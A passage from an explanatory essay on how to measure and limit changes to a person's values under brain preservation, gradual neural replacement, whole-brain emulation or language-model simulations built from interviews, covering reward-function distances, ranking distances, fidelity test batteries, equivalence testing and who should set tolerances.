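For the step from home to work, the first function's average reward is 1 from either place, so its standard form is 2 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. The second function averages −2 for steps out of work, 2 for steps out of home and 0 overall, so its standard form is 4 + 0.5 × (−2) − 2 − 0.5 × 0 = 1. The original rewards have a correlation of only 0.71, but the standard forms are identical, so the EPIC distance is zero. Zero is the right answer because, under both functions, the best course is to go to work and stay there.

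Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits the harm from acting on the wrong function. The loss, measured by the right function, is at most the distance multiplied by a constant. That constant depends on the coverage distribution, which is the researcher's choice of which steps to compare and how often to count each. If the comparison leaves out situations that will arise, the guarantee fails.

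Behaviour can conceal a difference in values. For example, a user may prefer A to B and B to C, while a program has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the program picks it and nobody notices the difference. If A becomes unavailable, the program picks C, the option the user likes least. Similarly, a patient who makes all her usual choices in the month after an operation may still have different values that would show only in circumstances she has not yet met.

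Later researchers have disputed how wide a range of situations a comparison should cover. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates a learned function on steps outside the data it was learned from, where its values are inaccurate. Similarly, a person's answers about extreme situations she has never faced may be little better than guesses. But a comparison that leaves out those situations could miss the difference that matters.

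A large EPIC distance doesn't always lead to a large loss. If a person's actions make no difference to what happens next, she loses nothing by acting on the wrong values. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that STARC, a later family of distances, sets both lower and upper limits on the difference in performance.

Nobody can write down a person's reward function, so EPIC is more useful as an example of how to design a distance measure than as a clinical test. Its design starts with a list of differences the measure should ignore. For a program, the list includes every difference that leaves the best course of action unchanged. That rule would not suit a person, because a loss of feeling would matter even if her behaviour stayed the same.

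### What no distance settles

The distance between two sets of values depends on which values are listed. Schwartz's list of nineteen values splits benevolence and self-direction into two values each but leaves achievement, stimulation and tradition whole. If the woman considering procedures X and Y used this longer list, and the two parts of each split value stayed together in her ranking, X would reverse four pairs instead of one, while Y would still reverse three. Y would then be the smaller change by Kendall distance, even though both procedures would affect her just as before.

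She also has to choose the weights. Weights based on position make changes to her highest-ranked values count most, while weights attached to particular values make changes to those values count more wherever they rank. She might give honesty extra weight because relatives tend to see a loss of moral traits as a loss of the person. She can use formal theory to check that her weights are consistent, but not to choose them. If she sets them only after learning what each procedure does, she can make almost any result look small. She also needs data to set the threshold for a worrying difference, because retest noise alone will usually produce a distance above zero.

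Researchers must also decide whether a changed belief counts as a change in values. When the donor from the first section learns that her charities achieve little, she comes to prefer keeping her money to giving it away. Her ranking of those two options has reversed, which is a Kendall distance of 1, but the distance between her old and new values is 0. The second figure is better for most purposes, since she has only responded to evidence. But a procedure could also leave a mother with a groundless belief that vaccines are dangerous. The distance between her old and new values would again be 0, even though she now refuses to have her children vaccinated. Bradley's model has an advantage here because it represents probabilities and desirabilities separately, so a researcher can report changes in each.

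The hardest decision is how to count changes that go together. Suppose a woman ranks self-direction first, then stimulation, security and conformity. After a burglary, she ranks security first, then conformity, self-direction and stimulation. The Kendall distance is 4 because four pairs of values have switched order, but the change could equally be described as a single move around Schwartz's circle, from openness to change towards conservation. It makes sense to count one change if the two values on each side express the same motive, and four if each reversed pair will lead her to settle a different kind of conflict differently.

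The Mahalanobis distance is a compromise that gives less weight to changes that usually occur together. If security and conformity both rise by one standard deviation and their changes are uncorrelated, the distance is 1.41. If the correlation between their changes is 0.5, the distance is 1.15 when both rise, but 2 when one rises and the other falls, because that combination is unusual. But the distance measures how unusual a change is, and a common change can still be a serious loss. The discount for related changes should probably be small anyway, because the circle accounted for only about a third of the variation in how people's values changed in the studies by Bardi and colleagues.

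The ten-value circle could also set the weight of each swap. Farnoud and colleagues argue that swapping similar items should count for less than swapping dissimilar ones. If two Canadian cities trade places in a ranking, hardly anyone's view of Canada changes, while a swap between Melbourne and Vienna might change how people see both countries. For values, the weight could be the number of steps between the two values around the circle. Benevolence and self-direction are two steps apart, so X would have a weight of 2. Y reverses achievement and stimulation (two steps), achievement and tradition (three) and stimulation and tradition (five), so its total weight would be 10. X is again the smaller change, by a wide margin. Two women with the same ranking and the same two procedures to choose from could therefore have good reason to choose differently if one weights her values by importance and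 the other by similarity.

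## Choosing a preservation or transition procedure

A person who has chosen a distance and her own weights can use them to compare procedures. People who hope to outlast an ordinary body discuss four kinds: preserving the brain's structure, replacing its neurons gradually, scanning it to build a whole brain emulation, and building a model from the person's answers to questions. As of late 2026, nobody has carried a person forward by any of them. The evidence comes from animals, small samples of human tissue and software, so for now she can mostly compare where each procedure could go wrong.

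### Structural brain preservation

Preservation helps a person only if someone later finds a way to revive her. In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, a technician pumps a fixative such as glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels to hold the brain's structure in place. The technician then adds antifreeze chemicals, slowly enough not to shrivel the tissue, and cools the brain until it becomes a glass-like solid. Researchers judge the result by whether it is traceable, meaning that they could use electron microscope images to follow every synapse (a connection between neurons) back to the neurons it joins.

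The founder of Nectome, a company that sells preservation, describes the evidence in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*. Two neuroscientists examined random samples from a pig brain and awarded the method a prize that required traceability. But the procedure had to start before death, which is illegal for people. Nectome has since adapted it to start within twelve minutes after death, and a pig brain preserved this way also appears traceable. A person would have to plan an assisted death to meet that deadline. The best human brain the founder has preserved is not traceable. It came from a man who had an assisted death about 90 minutes before preservation. The founder has a commercial interest in the method, but this last result goes against it.

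Longer delays do more damage. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a patient whose autopsy took place 20 hours after death. Her synapses were still discernible, but small cavities had formed throughout the surrounding tissue. Freezing without a fixative can also badly damage the brain. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a commentary on a 2026 paper about brain cryopreservation, describes rabbit brains in which ice from slow freezing had left large holes.

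Even a brain whose connections can be traced may not contain everything that matters. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, 70.5 per cent of whom thought long-term memories depended mainly on the pattern and strength of connections. The respondents did not agree on which physical features were critical, and they were asked about memories, not values. Storage also matters, because some molecules in fixed tissue become harder to detect over the years if the tissue stays in fluid. *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to store whole brains below freezing instead.

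Biostasis practitioners are more hopeful than doctors. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 practitioners. Of the 21 who answered, 17 said that traceable connections would convince them that the information critical for identity and most memories had probably survived. Four said no measurement of this kind would. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, 27.9 per cent of the physicians surveyed found some form of later revival plausible and 47 per cent found it implausible.

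### Gradual neural replacement

In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing a person's brain cells, one by one, with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. This gradual replacement is the least developed of the four procedures. No one has built a device that can replace a single neuron in a living human brain and keep all its connections. Surgeons have transplanted dopamine-producing cells grown from stem cells into people with Parkinson's disease, but these cells don't copy the connections of the cells that died.

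Gradual replacement is attractive because the person would stay conscious and could stop the procedure. But small losses can add up unnoticed, as they can under Parfit's daily threshold for connectedness. Suppose a surgeon works in ten stages, and each stage lowers the importance a woman gives to benevolence by 0.3 standard deviations. If she takes one test before each stage and one after, each loss is well below the 1.24 standard deviations needed to detect it, yet by the end she has lost 3. She would do better to compare every result with her scores from before the first stage. The loss would then probably show by the fifth stage, when it reached 1.5 standard deviations, but by then she may care less about stopping.

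### Scan-and-copy emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation also has to reproduce the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. To emulate a brain, researchers would record its activity while it is alive, map its wiring after death, and fit a model to both. The mapping destroys the brain, because researchers have to cut it into very thin slices. The table shows how far researchers had come by September 2025.

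| Animal | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About ten complete maps | About half | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps of adult brains | Tens of thousands | Predict the circuits used in feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain | Mostly single circuits, such as eye movement |
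| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Up to a million, about 1% | Pieces of cortex with partly guessed wiring |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | Tiny areas, in patients only | Tests of whether computers can run something so large |

Researchers had fully checked only 104 neurons in the human sample. Images of a whole human brain would take up at least 2 zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

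A wiring map also doesn't by itself give researchers a working model of a brain. Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the newsletter of a charity that promotes emulation, reported that in December 2025 nobody had a validated working model of any brain, even for animals with a few hundred neurons. A $100,000 prize for reading a non-trivial memory from a static wiring map was still open. This is discouraging for anyone relying on preservation, because researchers can't record activity in a preserved brain and would have to infer how it worked from its structure.

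### Models built from a person's answers

Researchers can already build models of people from what they say about themselves. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to hold two-hour conversations with 1,052 American adults, who also answered surveys and played games for real money. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview and survey answers, leaving out the questions they planned to test, and told it to imitate that person. Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent each person's own answers were.

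| Test | Model given only demographic facts | Model given interview and surveys | Participants two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey: same answer | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Five personality traits: correlation | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Money games: average error on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

On the survey, the fuller model was 72.8 per cent accurate, which is 92 per cent of the participants' own consistency of 79.5 per cent. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3 per cent of the time, so the model covered only about two thirds of the distance from that baseline to the participants' consistency. In the games, it did no better than guessing the group's average choice. This is a poor sign for values, because the games were the only one of these tests in which generosity cost people money.

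*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the widely repeated figure of 85 per cent, from an earlier version of the research, was also a share of people's own consistency, not the rate at which the answers agreed. It adds that such a score measures a narrow part of likeness to a person. Nobody tested whether a participant's close friends could tell the model from the person in conversation, or whether the likeness would last.

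Matching a person's answers does not show that the person has survived. A man who has listened to his wife for forty years might predict her answers as reliably as she repeats them, but he wouldn't become her. Some of the match comes from knowledge of people in general. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably make something up, because it never had the memory.

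An emulation is a better candidate because it would reproduce both a person's answers and their causes. But if the original person were still alive, the two could not be numerically identical. The practitioners surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues thought emulation was the most likely first route to revival but disagreed about whether it would be genuine revival. If a woman believes an emulation would be someone else, the match between its values and hers is no reason for her to choose it. Measures of value change can help her choose only among procedures she already accepts as survival, or as equally worth having.

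### Where values could change on the way

| Source of change | Procedures affected | Possible effect on values |
|---|---|---|
| Missed synapses | Preservation followed by emulation; emulation | Loss of memories and habits that support a value |
| Settings filled in from other brains | Emulation | Unusual values move towards typical ones |
| Chemical signals left out | Replacement; emulation | Memories survive but motivation changes |
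| Loss of the body | Emulation; model from answers | Less concern with pleasure, health or safety |
| New surroundings | All four | Priorities adapt to a new way of life |
| Questions nobody asked | Model from answers | The model supplies a typical answer |

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) cite a wiring map of a fruit fly larva that manual checks suggested was missing connections. They warn that such omissions in a person could erase or distort memories. No one knows how many omissions would matter. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex. This destroyed thousands of synapses but had no significant effect on the visual patterns those neurons responded to. It is unknown whether a person's loyalty to her friends is equally robust.

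Filled-in settings could be worse than random errors, because they might pull everyone toward the average. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure relates to function in small animals and applying the results to larger brains. If engineers filled the remaining gaps with averages from other people, an unusually brave woman might come back a little less brave, and an unusually timid man a little less timid. The group's average would stay the same, so a study of mean-level change would miss it. Something similar already happens in models built from people's answers. In Park and colleagues' study, the fuller models' answers varied only 87 per cent as much as the participants' own.

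Most brain models also leave out neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine alter how whole circuits respond. Parkinson's drugs that act on dopamine can cause compulsive gambling, so an emulation with accurate wiring but inaccurate chemistry might have a person's memories but different desires.

Losing a body is harder to classify. Someone who can no longer fall ill or go hungry might rate security lower because she has less to fear, a sensible response to her situation. She might also lose some of her sympathy for people who do fall ill. That sympathy might not return if she got a body again, but her concern for security probably would, much as some of the Finnish migrants' values began to shift back after their move.

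### Linssen and Koene's battery of tests

Linssen and Koene assume that emulation will work and ask how to choose among its many versions. Engineers will have to decide how many segments to divide each neuron into, how short to make each step of simulated time, and how precisely to store each number. Greater detail takes more computation, and nobody knows in advance which details matter. Linssen and Koene propose judging each version by its fidelity, measured by how closely the emulation's scores on a large battery of tests match the original person's.

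Some of the tests compare patterns of electrical activity in the model with those in a brain. Others cover planning, attention, memory, language, dexterity, social understanding, a person's professional skills and specific events from her life. The emulation should match the person rather than score highly, so an emulation of a dyslexic man should also be dyslexic. Linssen and Koene don't specify how close the scores must be, and they call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for assessing fidelity.

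The battery barely covers values. It includes tests of prosocial behaviour and a questionnaire on spiritual change, and the paper mentions personality tests in passing, but it names no values questionnaire. An emulation could do well at card sorting and mental rotation, recognise every family photograph, and still have lost all interest in honesty. Adding one of the longer versions of Schwartz's questionnaire would be easy. It would also make sense to add choices that require the person to give something up, since self-reports and money games gave such different results for Park and colleagues' models.

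Linssen and Koene expect personality, needs, desires and goals to shift once a person has left her body. They therefore suggest giving the first battery of tests directly after the upload, to separate the effects of the new hardware from those of the new life. That is a good reason to test early, and ordinary drift is also close to zero over a day or two. But a person who has just learned that the procedure worked may be elated or frightened, and her mood could look like a change in values. Some faults would also take time to appear. For example, if the model's connections strengthened a little too readily, the person might be unchanged on the first day and fanatical after a year. The immediate test is best for finding the cause of a change, but later tests are needed to show whether the person's values last.

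### A decision procedure

The earlier results about measurement and drift can be put together as follows.

1. The person lists the values she wants to track and fixes her weights and distance measure before she learns how any procedure would affect them.
2. She takes the tests repeatedly over several months.
3. A researcher estimates her retest noise from the differences between sessions a few weeks apart.
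4. The researcher adds the ordinary drift expected over the time she will have lived through.
5. She sets a tolerance, which is the largest excess change she would accept.
6. She chooses a procedure using results from earlier patients.
7. Afterwards, the researcher uses an equivalence test to check whether her own change is within the tolerance.

For one value measured with a reliability of 0.80, the typical retest noise between two tests is 0.63 standard deviations. The slower estimate of ordinary drift is 0.2 over a year. If the two are independent, they combine as

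√(0.63² + 0.2²) = 0.66

Without any procedure, 95 per cent of people's scores would move by less than 1.3 standard deviations (1.96 × 0.66). A larger move suggests excess change.

The fourth step counts lived time rather than calendar time. A woman stored for 80 years has had no experiences that could change her, so allowing for 80 years of drift would excuse a great deal of damage. A person emulated at ten times normal speed would live through ten years in one calendar year and should have an allowance for ten years of drift.

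An equivalence test is necessary because failing to find a change is not evidence that there was none. With an ordinary significance test, a company could make its procedure look safe by testing a few patients with a short questionnaire. In an equivalence test, the researcher assumes that the change exceeds the tolerance until the data rule this out. A common method is to calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the true change and accept the result only if the whole interval falls within the tolerance.

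Suppose the tolerance is 1 standard deviation in either direction, and the test comes so soon after the procedure that drift is negligible. With one test before and one after, the interval extends 1.645 × 0.632 = 1.04 on each side of the measured change. That exceeds the tolerance, so even someone with identical scores could not pass. With four tests before and four after, the interval extends only 0.52 on each side.

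| Measured change | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.22 to 0.82 | Within tolerance |
| 0.7 | 0.18 to 1.22 | Undecided |
| 1.6 | 1.08 to 2.12 | Outside tolerance |

With those eight tests, a person whose values hadn't changed would pass on any one value about 87 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, she would pass on all ten only about 25 per cent of the time. Doubling the tests to eight before and eight after would raise the pass rate for a single value to about 95 per cent. A healthy person could spread the tests over a year, but a dying patient may not have that long and would do better to concentrate on the two or three values she cares about most.

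### Two procedures with different risks

Suppose a woman has ranked ten values and learned how much two procedures change people, after allowing for noise and drift. Procedure X always reverses 5 of the 45 pairs of values. Procedure Y reverses 3 pairs in 95 per cent of cases and 15 pairs in the other 5 per cent. Y's average is

0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 15 = 3.6

So Y changes people less on average, but its worst result is three times as large as X's.

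| Rule | X | Y | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest average change | 5 | 3.6 | Y |
| Smallest worst case | 5 | 15 | X |
| Lowest risk of exceeding 6 pairs | 0% | 5% | X |
| Lowest risk of exceeding 4 pairs | 100% | 5% | Y |

The last two rows show why she needs to fix the tolerance in advance. Otherwise, someone trying to sell her X could suggest a limit of 6 pairs, and someone selling Y could suggest 4.

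A change of 5 pairs could mean that her most important value fell to sixth place, while a change of 15 could mean that the order of her top six values reversed. Two unrelated rankings of ten values differ by 22.5 pairs on average, so a change of 15 is two thirds of that average.

Averaging the pairs treats a change of 15 as only three times as bad as a change of 5. If she counts the smaller changes at face value, as 3 and 5, she should prefer X once the extreme change seems worse to her than

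(5 − 0.95 × 3) ÷ 0.05 = 43

That is 8.6 times as bad as X's certain change. Many people would probably consider it at least that bad, particularly if the six values included loyalty to their children. Others might accept a 5 per cent risk of it to avoid the certain loss of their first priority. Neither choice is irrational, but a person who couldn't undo the result has a good reason to give the extreme outcome more weight.

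Real patients would not know Y's risk exactly. If only 20 people had used Y, there would be a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) that none had suffered the extreme change. Y would then appear to tie with X on the risk of exceeding 6 pairs and look better by every other rule in the table. Patients would need to see 59 people in a row avoid the extreme change to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below 5 per cent. The first few dozen people to use any procedure must choose without that assurance, so they have more reason to ask how it could fail than to compare averages.

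### Why one good result is not enough

A procedure that froze a person's values would pass all these tests. The distance between her values and her earlier ones would still be zero after ten years, but no one could argue her out of a prejudice anymore.

Models built from a person's answers already come close to this. Park and colleagues' models rely on a fixed interview transcript, so unless someone added to it, they would keep answering roughly as the person would have in the year of the interview. Brain models vary, and Zanichelli and colleagues rate them on whether their connections are static or can grow and disappear, and on whether they can learn over seconds, days or years. A model that could learn only for a few days would easily pass an immediate test.

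Memory tests would not reveal the fault either, because a person might keep learning facts while her values stayed fixed. Later checks should therefore look for too little change as well as too much. This is nearly impossible with one person, since ten years of ordinary drift in a single value is usually too small to detect, but it is easier with a group. If a hundred people had lived as emulations for ten years, the correlation between their old and new scores, corrected for measurement error, should be roughly 0.83, as in the Dutch panel. A correlation close to 1 would suggest that their values had stopped developing. One well below 0.83 would suggest damage, or a way of life so different that the panel was no longer a fair comparison.

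A researcher could present a person with a good argument against one of her less important opinions, or ask her to spend a month on something unfamiliar, and see whether it made any difference. The person should agree to this beforehand. If she keeps her opinion, she may simply have a better argument.

### Backups and second attempts

The procedures also differ in how much a person could undo. In gradual replacement, the surgeon can stop but can't put back the neurons already removed. A preserved brain stays as it is until someone scans it, so a person could leave instructions to wait for a better method, though storage could fail in the meantime. With an emulation, the operator could keep the original scan and earlier versions of the model. Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell different levels of backup, as they do for other data.

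Backups could change the choice between X and Y. If Y's extreme result comes from a random fault in building the model, the operator could detect it and rebuild the model from the scan. The chance of two extreme results in a row would be 0.05², or 1 in 400. But if the fault were in the scan itself, every new attempt would reproduce it.

Restoring a backup also raises a moral problem. By the time a test shows that 15 pairs have changed, a person exists who holds the new values and may want to keep them. Restoring the earlier version would at best suspend her and at worst end her life. The original woman could leave an instruction to restore the backup, but she would then be like the Russian nobleman, who tried to bind a later self with different ideals. Her instruction seems to carry most weight in the first hours, when the changed person has formed few attachments or plans of her own. After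 ten years it would carry very little, and the restored backup would also lack everything learned since. An operator who found an extreme change could pause the model while others decided what to do, which would at least avoid an irreversible mistake.

### Who may set the tolerance

The person undergoing the procedure has the strongest claim to set both her own tolerance and her own weights, because she will bear the loss. Her relatives can advise her, but they may want to keep her as she is for their own convenience. The company offering the procedure should have no say in the tolerance, because a wider one would make its product cheaper to build and easier to approve.

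Personal choice may not be enough protection. Linssen and Koene foresee a market in which only the rich can afford the most faithful emulations. A poor man might then accept a tolerance of 15 pairs because the alternative was death, and his consent would be weak evidence of how much change he found acceptable. Linssen and Koene suggest that regulations could set a minimum fidelity. A legal minimum makes sense for preventing faults that almost nobody would choose, such as losing the ability to revise one's values, as long as people remain free to ask for higher fidelity. But a strict minimum could price out some people who might reasonably prefer a flawed procedure to none.

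A person may also want to change. Someone who has been anxious all her life might welcome valuing security much less but refuse to value benevolence any less. She could set separate tolerances for a rise and a fall in each value. She should also write down her reasons, because anyone who revives her after a century in storage may use tests that don't exist yet, and won't be able to tell from her tolerances alone what she was trying to protect.
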